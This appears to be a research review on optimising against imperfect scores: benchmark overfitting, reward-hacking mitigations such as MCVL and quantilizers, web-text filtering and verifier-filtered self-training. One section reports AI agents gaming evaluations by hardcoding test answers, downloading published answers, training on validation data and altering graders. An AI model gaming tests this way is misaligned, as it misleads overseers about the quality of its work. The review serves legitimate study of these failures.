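Human researchers have reused benchmarks for years with less harm than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues cite two studies from 2019. In one, researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. The other examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting.

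Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies can usually be described briefly, for example by a type of network, a training method and a few settings. They tested this on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and the training of a reward model. An "explorer" agent ran up to several hundred experiments and saw the exact validation scores. Another agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the "reproducer", received only this summary and the training data, so it could copy details specific to the validation set only if they fit in the summary.

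At 38 of the 41 points where an explorer set a new best score, the reproducer's validation result was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. The three failures came from two image tasks, where the short prompts left out too much detail. In a separate test on language modelling, prompts of 16 tokens were enough, but results were much worse with eight.

The 5% threshold is lenient. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, agents reached about 94% accuracy, but a reproducer with an empty prompt got 91%, which is close enough to pass, so reproduction proves little on that task. The formal guarantee for these prompts is also weak. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the validation set has 5,000 examples, the margin for a 32-token prompt is about 19 points, because the formula counts every possible string of tokens.

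Scores on data that the explorers never saw are more direct evidence, and they stayed close to the validation scores throughout, on all eight tasks. In a second experiment, explorers that received only the ladder's one-bit answers did at least as well on the unseen data as those that saw exact scores. The explorers apparently needed to know which changes helped, but not by exactly how much. For the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the formula gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and unseen data were between 0 and 1.9 points.

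Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting to find out whether the test could detect it. They let the explorers open the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". For several tasks, they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The explorers had produced this gap by training on the validation examples.

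Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorers at every one of these 38 checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result is therefore a useful warning sign, and checking for it requires no fresh data. But the test only had to catch large, blatant overfitting, and it would miss a score inflated by one or two points. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of access to the data, because the researchers changed both for every task.

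### Agents that game the measurement

The counting argument assumes that the agent learns about the validation set only from the answers to its submissions. It doesn't apply to an agent that can read the labels or edit the scoring program. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) defines reward hacking in such runs as gaining reward by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. Its examples include writing false result files, changing the grader, training on the test data and reporting only the favourable results.

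This can happen without an instruction to maximise the score by any means possible. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write a program that finds verses of the Quran in error-prone speech transcripts. Each agent made three attempts with the same instructions. Codex's average error score was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078. But each of Codex's programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's had none. These numbers were largely memorised answers to particular test recordings.

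The researchers then repeated the experiment with a separate test set, which they told both agents about. They also removed the right answers from the error reports and kept the runs apart from each other. The memorised answers disappeared, and so did the gap between the agents' scores on the recordings they worked with. On the new recordings, Codex was better at finding and dividing verses, with an error of 0.085 against the other agent's 0.121. So its earlier gaming had inflated its score, but its general method wasn't necessarily worse. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them stopped the memorisation.

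Hiding the labels doesn't help if an agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the same Meta agent on 20 tasks taken from recent research, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. These ranged from outright copying to choosing a ready-made model that had already learned a very similar task. On a set of questions about company finances, the agent downloaded the published answers and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous record of 0.78.

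The same gap appears in ordinary programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. All the leading agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

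Choosing agents by hidden results may reduce this behaviour. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. Over eight days it tried 99 rewrites, graded each version on the same set of tasks and accepted seven. Agents saw only a public score while working on a task, but they were graded on private data. The best version's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The final version also beat the original on four outside benchmarks, so the gain did not come only from reusing the same tasks.

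The researchers then measured reward hacking on a kind of task that was not used in the selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A result counted as a hack if the kernel was more than 2% faster in an isolated test but crashed in a real training run or kept less than half of its speed gain there.

| Agent | Share of 38 cases with reward hacking |
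|---|---|
| Original version | 55% |
| Best version after 47 rewrites | 39% |
| Final version | 32% |
| Agent built by human engineers | 39% |

The final version hacked about 12 of the 38 cases, compared with 21 for the original. Its lead over the human-built agent is about three cases, which could easily be chance. The definition of hacking also counts kernels that work badly in a new setting, so the rates don't measure deliberate cheating.

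The system never selected for less hacking, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites reduced it. They suggest that some safeguards added during the run may have contributed, including a reminder in the agent's prompts that hidden data would decide its score. The private grades may also have favoured agents whose gains carried over to new data. Another accepted rewrite fixed a scoring program that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that the agent's code could change part of the evaluation that graded it.

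## Letting a learned score decide what a learner trains on

A research agent that keeps or undoes each change uses a score to choose between programs. A score can also determine which data a learner trains on. The learner then never receives the score as its reward, but it learns from whatever passes the filter, so one wrong filtering decision can affect everything the learner does afterwards.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built such a gate for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them. Each experience records a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation. Sometimes the observed reward differs from the one the developers intended, for instance because a faulty sensor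 reports a bonus. Training on such experiences can teach the agent to trigger the fault. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) is designed to keep them out of the agent's memory.

### Two forecasts for each new experience

MCVL estimates how good a policy is by adding up predicted rewards over n simulated steps and using a value function to estimate the rewards after that, as a planner with limited lookahead does. A reward model predicts the reward for each action. The developers first fit the reward model and the value function to experiences without faulty rewards. Each new experience then goes through five steps.

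1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the experience without a check, which saves computation.
2. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains one on the stored experiences and the other on the stored experiences plus the new one, for the same number of training steps.
3. It runs both copies in a simulation from the same starting situations and estimates how good each one is.
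4. If the copy trained with the new experience scores at least as high as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, the agent discards it and starts the task again.
5. The real agent takes one training step on its stored experiences, which also updates the reward model and the value function.

The estimate is frozen during each comparison, so both copies face the same standard. Between comparisons it changes, because step 5 retrains it.

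In one test task, an agent moves a box up or down by stepping on arrows, and the intended behaviour is to move it up. A cell at the bottom gives a bonus of 5 points, so the agent earns the most reward by collecting the bonus repeatedly while moving the box down. The reward model learned from a version of the task without the bonus. When the agent first receives the bonus, the reward is far from the model's prediction, so MCVL compares two copies of the agent. The copy trained with the new experience pursues the bonus, and the frozen estimate scores it lower than the other copy, so the agent discards the experience. In a variant where collecting the bonus didn't interfere with moving the box up, MCVL rejected no experiences and the agent learned the best policy.

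### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds (small games on a grid) and three simulated robots, using ten random seeds per task. In one gridworld, an agent could step into a bucket that made every tomato plant look watered. In another, the agent was penalized for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor was present. A robot arm could earn 50 points by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps. The researchers compared MCVL with an ordinary learner and with an ideal agent trained on the intended reward, which developers normally don't have.

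The ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards. With MCVL, final performance on the intended goal was comparable to the ideal agent's in all seven tasks. In the tomato task, MCVL worked only when the simulation in step 3 tracked the real state of the plants instead of what the agent saw. MCVL made training the robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

Variations on the box task indicate which parts of the method matter.

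- Comparing the agent before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value function rates the new behaviour highly, and by then the estimate rates it highly too.
- Discarding every experience with a surprising reward kept the agent from finding the best policy, because some surprises are useful.
- Storing rejected experiences with a large penalty worked less well than discarding them. The penalties also discouraged the copies from the bad behaviour in later forecasts, so comparing the copies no longer revealed it.
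- Without any training on clean experiences, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. After 300 such training steps, it succeeded with all ten seeds.

In the supervisor task, MCVL detected harmful experiences less consistently when the grid looked unfamiliar. Showing ten supervisors instead of one changed only the grid's appearance, but the reward model's predictions became much less accurate.

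A common alternative is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether the ideal policy would rank above both the trusted policy and the hacking policy at any penalty strength. In a gridworld about collecting diamonds instead of rocks, no strength worked for any seed. In the supervisor task, some strength worked for 40% to 100% of seeds, depending on how they derived the policies and measured the departure.

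### The same learned score as a gate and as a reward

Opryshko and colleagues directly compared the two uses of a learned score. They removed the gate, froze the reward model after its initial training and used its predictions as the agent's reward. The agent then stored every experience and trained to maximise this fixed score.

In five of the seven tasks, this agent matched the ideal one. A reward model fitted to a modest amount of clean data was good enough for those tasks, even though the agent optimised it directly throughout training. In the supervisor task, where the model's predictions were wrong, true performance collapsed. Nine of the ten runs ended below the ideal agent's worst run, while MCVL stayed at the ideal agent's level. Performance also fell in the tomato task, but the comparison with MCVL isn't fair there because MCVL had a simulation of the true state of the plants.

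The average can hide a rare failure. One of the five successful tasks involved a four-legged robot called Ant. In one of its ten runs, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted total reward rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its real performance collapsed. Because this happened in only one run, the average barely changed.

The evidence for preferring the gate to the frozen reward therefore comes mainly from the supervisor task. The experiment also changed two things at once, since MCVL had both a gate and a reward model that kept learning, while the other reward model was frozen and had no gate. Opryshko and colleagues could hardly have avoided this, because a reward model that kept learning without a gate would have learned the faulty bonuses.

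### What one decision can cost

Let V be the true value of a policy and S its estimated value, and suppose S is within ε of V for both copies. If the agent stores an experience, then

V(with) ≥ S(with) − ε ≥ S(without) − ε ≥ V(without) − 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimate, and the middle step is the rule for storing an experience. Storing an experience that meets the rule is therefore at most 2ε worse than leaving it out. By the same reasoning, storing a discarded experience would have gained less than 2ε.

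If the simulation is exact, Opryshko and colleagues show that ε is at most

ε_R · (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) + γ^n · ε_Q,

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. Most of the gridworld tests used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which gives about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. If the reward model is off by at most 0.05 and the value function by at most 1, ε is at most 1. One wrong decision could then cost up to 2, on a scale that runs from −20 to 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the same estimate judges both copies and many of its errors cancel.

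### What a series of decisions can cost

Opryshko and colleagues' bound covers a single decision. The extension below to a series of decisions uses the same inequalities but is not in their paper. It concerns a simpler gate, which compares each proposed new state of a system with its current state. A state could be a policy, a program or a design.

Suppose the system starts at x_0 and reaches x_T after T accepted changes. One fixed score S never falls from one accepted state to the next, and it is within ε of the true value V at every state visited. Then

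V(x_T) ≥ S(x_T) − ε ≥ S(x_0) − ε ≥ V(x_0) − 2ε.

The total loss is at most 2ε, whatever the value of T. The errors at the states in between cancel because each of those states' scores is added as the end of one change and subtracted as the start of the next. The same argument works for any two states along the way, so the system also never falls more than 2ε below the best state it has reached.

If a new score replaces the old one before each decision, this cancellation fails. Each decision can then make the system worse by 2ε, and T decisions can make it worse by 2εT. Suppose every proposed change makes the system worse by 2ε, and the score used for each decision is ε too low for the current state and ε too high for the next one. The two states then get equal scores, and the gate accepts the change. The next score is too low for the same state that the previous score rated too high. With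 ε = 1, a hundred decisions can lose 200 in this way, compared with at most 2 under one fixed score.

Such a loss can be detected by scoring the system's current state with both the old and the new model at every replacement. In the example, each of the 99 replacements lowers the current state's score by 2. Adding up the changes in score gives a sharper limit, 2ε plus the net amount by which the replacements lowered the current state's score.

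Retraining the score can be safer than keeping it fixed, because retraining may make ε much smaller and real errors rarely combine as badly as in the example. But retraining has to reduce ε a great deal to improve the worst case over a long series.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved related results about agents that can rewrite their own policies. In one result, an agent scores each time step with a utility function that is wrong by at most ε, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted total. Its total is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible, where γ is the discount factor. This limit doesn't grow over time, because the agent judges every rewrite by the same function. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2.

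Another agent has the correct utility function but may choose actions up to ε worse than the best. Its shortfall at step t can reach ε/γ^(t−1), because a loss at step t is discounted by a factor of γ^(t−1) when measured from the start. The agent can therefore switch to a policy that will do very badly later and still be within ε of the best. With the same numbers, the shortfall can reach 100, everything the agent could gain, after about 920 steps. These are worst cases, but they suggest that applying the right score carelessly can do more damage in the long run than applying a slightly wrong score consistently.

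Noisy measurements make consistency difficult, because a lucky test result can look like an improvement. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore test each candidate against the current version on fresh samples. They allow the k-th test an error chance of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these chances add up to at most δ however many tests there are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the underlying score never falls. If that score is also within ε of the true value at every state visited, the 2ε limit applies. In one of their simulations, a gate without this safeguard adopted any candidate that did better on eight sampled problems. In 76.5% of its 40-round runs, it accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

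Medical statisticians call a similar problem *bio-creep*. If a regulator approves each new version of a product as long as it is at most slightly worse than the last, small losses can add up over many approvals.

### Leaving the familiar region

The 2ε limit for a fixed score depends on the score's largest error at any state visited, and the gate's decisions determine which states are visited. In the earlier straight-line example, every step of the search raised the predicted value. If the error had stayed within the 0.17 found among the measured designs, the design's true value could have fallen by at most 0.34. By step 12, far outside the data, it had fallen by 2.16. The prediction was then almost 13 too high, so the limit still held, but at about 26 it was too loose to be useful. An ε measured on familiar cases therefore can't be relied on to limit the loss when a series of changes leads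 away from them.

MCVL has neither guarantee for a series of decisions, even in familiar situations. The first fails because its estimate changes between decisions, and the second because it compares two forecasts with each other and not with the agent's current policy. Suppose the current policy is worth 60, and further training would lower this to 50 without the new experience or 51 with it. MCVL correctly stores the experience, but the agent may still lose 9 points, even if the estimate is perfect. The comparison only measures whether an experience helps relative to leaving it out, so it doesn't prevent a decline that has other causes. The agent also never becomes either of the copies, because it takes one training step where they took hundreds or thousands, and then encounters new experiences.

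Opryshko and colleagues also point out that MCVL can't reject flawed behavior that its estimate already scores highly. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. If the reward model has learned to score these items highly, a policy that collects more of them gets a higher score and passes the gate. A poor initial estimate can also persist, because later training uses only the experiences that passed.

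### Filtering web text ever more strictly

Developers of language models use a much simpler gate on a far larger scale. They start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and train a small classifier to recognise text that resembles a trusted collection. The classifier scores each document separately, and the developers train the language model only on those that score highly. The larger the share of documents they discard, the stronger the optimisation pressure.

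*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) was an early test of how discarding more documents affects the trained model. Leo Gao reconstructed the type of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and varied its strictness, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents. OpenAI's own filter discarded about 98.7%. Gao trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of text from each setting, so a shortage of text can't explain the differences. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. On almost every task, the strictest setting Gao tested didn't produce the best model.

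Gao suspected that the classifier measured resemblance to its trusted collection, which came from web pages linked on Reddit, more than quality. He found that the share of the text it kept that resembled books stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined earlier. He attributed the fall in accuracy to regressional Goodhart, but selecting for independent, normally distributed noise would only slow the improvement. The loss of whole kinds of text explains the fall better. A document's value also depends on what else is in the training set, so a filter that judges documents one at a time can leave a poor mix even if each judgement is reasonable. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports a recent example, in which a widely used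 classifier probably favoured ordinary prose over code. Adding code selected for diversity gave the best overall results.

Stricter filtering doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition. They used six trusted collections and measured accuracy mainly on school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter, and they report a drop at the strictest settings only for a collection of mathematical web pages.

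Yet as the filter got stricter, the models' ability to predict the text of the trusted collections usually improved and then got worse. With two collections, strict filtering left the model worse at this than no filtering. The classifier gives high scores to documents that are common in the trusted collection and rare on the web. A strict filter therefore removes text like the more ordinary parts of the trusted collection, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that predictions got worse on exactly those parts. The filtered data did not closely match the trusted collection, but it still improved the results the researchers wanted. Whether stricter filtering by the same score eventually makes a model worse depends on how true quality is measured.

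### Scores for style and the effect of model size

Newer classifiers are meant to measure educational value instead of resemblance to a collection. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, and two other classifiers were more sensitive to the rewriting. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the documents scored 2 or less before rewriting and passed a common threshold afterwards. Some rewrites may have been clearer, so not every change in score is necessarily an error. But human annotators scored a sample of 100 documents 0.77 points lower, on average, than a language model of the kind used to label the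 classifier's training data. The sample deliberately favoured documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

How strictly to filter training text depends on how much computation goes into training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a classifier trained to find documents similar to benchmark questions. Keeping the top-scoring 3% of text was best for models trained with 10^20 arithmetic operations. The estimate for 10^23 operations was the top 30%, which appears to be an extrapolation, since the training runs went up to only 10^22. Models trained on text chosen to match particular benchmarks did best on those benchmarks, but their broader abilities were weaker.

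In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) went further and compared filtered text with unfiltered text. They applied five filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and the strictest kept 2.1% of it. Most of the filters helped the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually made better predictions when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, even though the test text was cleaner than the sample. Some large models even benefited from additional web pages whose words were in random order, as long as these pages didn't make up too much of the data.

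This experiment measures a different drawback of strict selection. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same text many times. The filter may have picked good documents but performed worse because it left too few of them. Gao, by contrast, kept the amount of text equal, so his result shows a problem with the selection itself. At full scale, unfiltered text may also need far more compute to gain an advantage. Mohri and colleagues predict that it would overtake a standard filtered version of a 240-trillion-token archive at about 10^30 operations, a hundred million times the 10^22 used in the largest benchmark-matching runs.

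The classifier gives a document the same score regardless of the size of the model being trained, but the document's value depends on that size. A large model can learn from a messy page that would only hinder a small one, so a threshold that was right when the developers chose it can become too strict as their models grow.

### Filtering a model's own output

A filter can act repeatedly on the same learner if the learner produces its own training data. Without a filter, repeatedly retraining a model on its own output often makes it worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a cycle in which a model generates examples, a fixed verifier rejects some of them, and the model retrains on the rest.

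For linear regression, they proved that a suitable version of this process moves the model towards the verifier's best guess, and that the model eventually reaches it if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the end point. The final error is therefore the verifier's bias, regardless of the starting model.

The path can differ. In a simplified example, the true answer is 0, the verifier's best guess is 1, and each round halves the model's distance from 1.

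| Round | Model starts at 3 | Model starts at −3 | Model starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| After many rounds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first model improves and levels off. The second improves until it is exactly right, then gets worse. The third starts better than the verifier and gets worse from the first round. All three use the same verifier, so its accuracy alone doesn't determine whether more rounds help. The harm is bounded, as it is for a fixed score, where the limit is 2ε.

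Yi and colleagues then tested the process on a generator of handwritten digits that had learned from only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the 10% of generated images that looked most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The generator's best error score was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images. Part of this gap came from lost variety, because the verifier rejected digits in unusual styles more often than ordinary ones. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

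## Ways to limit the damage and what they cost

The verifier that filtered generated digits limited how good the generator could become. Most developers also have only an imperfect score, so they have to use it more carefully. They can select less strongly, rely on the score less where it is most likely to be wrong, or take some measurements of the true objective.

### Finding the turning point from labelled answers

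The simplest way to select less strongly is to stop adding candidates once true quality stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find that point.

1. Collect a set of answers, each with its learned score and a label for its true quality.
2. Replace each score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N·u^(N−1), so use these factors to work out the average true quality for any N from the same labels.
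4. Choose the N at which this average stops rising.

The method needs the labels only once, so they can come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use, though that judge's errors remain. The method gives one N for all questions, but the turning point can differ between questions.

HedgeTune also needs labels for the answers that make accuracy fall. In the earlier trap example, a tenth of answers are correct, and one in 1,000 is a trap, a wrong answer that outscores all the correct ones. With enough labels, HedgeTune would choose about 45 candidates, for an accuracy of 95%. But 1,000 randomly chosen labelled answers contain no trap 37% of the time. In those cases the estimated accuracy curve never falls, so the developer sees no reason to stop adding candidates.

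In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) replace the labels with an assumption about how wrong the score can be. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The true reward and the learned one are two sets of weights, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. When the angle is 0°, both rewards rank all policies the same way.

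Suppose the angle between the learned reward and the true reward is at most θ, and the next change in behaviour makes an angle φ with the learned reward. The change then makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward, so the true reward keeps rising as long as that sum is below 90°. If θ is 30°, training can safely continue until φ reaches 60°, where the learned reward rises half as fast per unit of change as it would if the change were in its direction. The larger θ is, the sooner training has to stop.

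Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small artificial environments. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, true reward never fell, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most would still be rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed.

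### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-N* keeps a large batch but doesn't always take the top answer. It picks answer i with probability proportional to

e^(λ·s_i),

where s_i is the answer's score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. A single overrated answer then has to compete with many slightly lower-scoring ones.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the score exactly right except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-N. They could use the true quality to tune λ, so a developer with few labels should expect a smaller gain.

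Khattar and colleagues applied soft choice to their robot with a faulty simulator, using 75 candidates per decision. For each fault, the table shows the best of four strengths. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely.

| Fault in the simulator | Always the top candidate | Best soft choice |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
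| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each rate comes from 600 episodes. If the episodes were independent, even the largest gain would be only about one and a half standard errors. No strength was best for every fault, and the softest setting lost most of the benefit of selecting.

*Best-of-Poisson* instead makes the number of candidates random. It draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, generates that many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It almost achieves the highest possible average score for a given KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, for the same average score rank, its divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above the minimum.

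That makes it an efficient way to pursue the score, but randomness alone gives little protection from the score's errors. In the trap example, the best μ is about 45 and gives 94.5% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for a fixed batch of 45. The protection comes from choosing a moderate μ, which requires the same labels as choosing N.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how much more likely any bad action can become, without needing to identify which actions are bad. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal with the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that does so regardless of whether it causes a crash.

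The developer chooses a base distribution of actions that are usually acceptable, such as those people have taken. A quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the base distribution. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches choosing the top-scoring action.

The guarantee has a short proof. Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely and every other action becomes impossible (an action at the boundary falls in between). So the new probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

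average cost under Q = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)·c(a)/q = (average cost under D)/q.

If one base action in 10 million causes an accident costing $1 million, the average cost is $0.10 per action. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's average cost is at most $10 per action, even if the score ranks the dangerous action first. A system that always chose the top-scoring action could cause the accident every time.

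In a long series of decisions, the limit on damage depends on whether the quantilizer chooses single actions or whole plans. Choosing each action with q = 0.01 multiplies its expected cost by at most 100. If each decision separately has a base cost of $0.10, then 1,000 decisions cost at most $10,000 on average. But if the damage requires three particular actions in a row, that sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. Choosing between whole plans keeps the factor at 100 but allows much less selection, equivalent over ten decisions to a factor of only about 1.6 per decision.

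Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no method with the same limit on how much it raises any action's probability has a better guarantee than quantilization. He also shows why the guarantee requires that the unscored loss never be negative. Benefits that the score leaves out can offset harm in the base distribution's average, while the top fraction contains only the harm. Suppose the average unscored loss is 0.1 and the top fraction, q, is 0.01. If no action has an unscored benefit, the quantilizer's average loss is at most 10. If actions can have unscored benefits of up to 1, that limit rises to 109.

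Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot trained to maximise it leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved better true results than systems trained to maximise the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

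### Pessimism through rejection

A quantilizer treats all actions in its top fraction alike. InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose in place of best-of-N, favours higher scores but limits how strongly. Larger values of its main setting, β, make this limit stricter. For scores between 0 and 1, the method works as follows.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c for which the average of max(0, score − c) over these answers equals β.
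3. Go through the answers one at a time. Accept an answer above the cutoff with probability (score − c)/(1 − c), and reject any answer below it.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return another random answer.

The accepted answers follow a distribution that multiplies each answer's original probability by max(0, score − c)/β. This factor is at most 1 + 1/β, so with β = 0.01 no answer becomes more than 101 times as likely. In best-of-N, the corresponding limit is N, so it rises with every additional candidate. With this method, β sets the target distribution, and more candidates only bring the result closer to it.

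If soft best-of-N weights each answer by e^(score/β), a rare top-scoring answer can become up to e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 times, compared with 11 times for Huang and colleagues' method.

They prove that, ignoring constants and for large enough N, the loss is at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε the score's root-mean-square error. The second term is the cost of too much caution, and the third is the cost of too little. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal and matches the best possible worst-case guarantee. In the earlier example with C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this β is 0.001. For a fixed β, the bound holds however large N becomes. Quality can still fall from an early peak, but not below the guaranteed level.

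A developer rarely knows C or ε, so β needs tuning as well. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on up to 8,192 candidates, using the best β for each combination. On GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the base policy, best-of-N with the weak OASST reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this loss but raised accuracy by only 0.9%, which is within one standard error of no change. With the strongest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism raised accuracy by 12.4% and best-of-N raised it by 13.1%. Many of the differences across their tasks were too small to distinguish from chance.

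### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers, even those the reward model is unlikely to misjudge. For their own method, *caution*, they train a small network on ordinary answers from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal activity at one layer. The network should predict well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unfamiliar ones. They then subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from each answer's score and choose the answer with the highest result.

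Training this network requires example questions but not their correct answers, and using it takes about as much computation as scoring each answer a second time. The researchers trained it only on GSM8K questions. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates and OASST as the reward model.

| Questions | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
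| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combination also beat the score's peak of 79.3%. In the laundry problem described earlier, the wrong answer that OASST had ranked first fell to 996th of 1,000. But a penalty that reduces a misleading score's influence can't make the score informative. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave the best results.

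Formatting probably explains part of both the fall and this improvement, because familiar answers usually gave the final number in the required form. Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, it was 76.0% at a weight of 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, so some labelled questions still help a developer choose the weight.

Larger networks predicted the reward model's activity better but led to slightly lower accuracy, because they also predicted it well for unfamiliar answers and so gave less warning of them. Yu and colleagues prove that caution outperforms best-of-N in a simplified linear model, under strong conditions. In general, though, an unfamiliar answer can still be right. If the base policy occasionally finds an unusually good proof, the penalty lowers the proof's score, much as a conservative surrogate marks down a good design outside its data.

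### Combining several scores

An *ensemble* uses several reward models and averages their scores or takes the lowest. Averaging n models divides the variance of their independent errors by n but leaves shared errors unchanged. If each model's error has variance 1, and half of that variance is shared, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.5.

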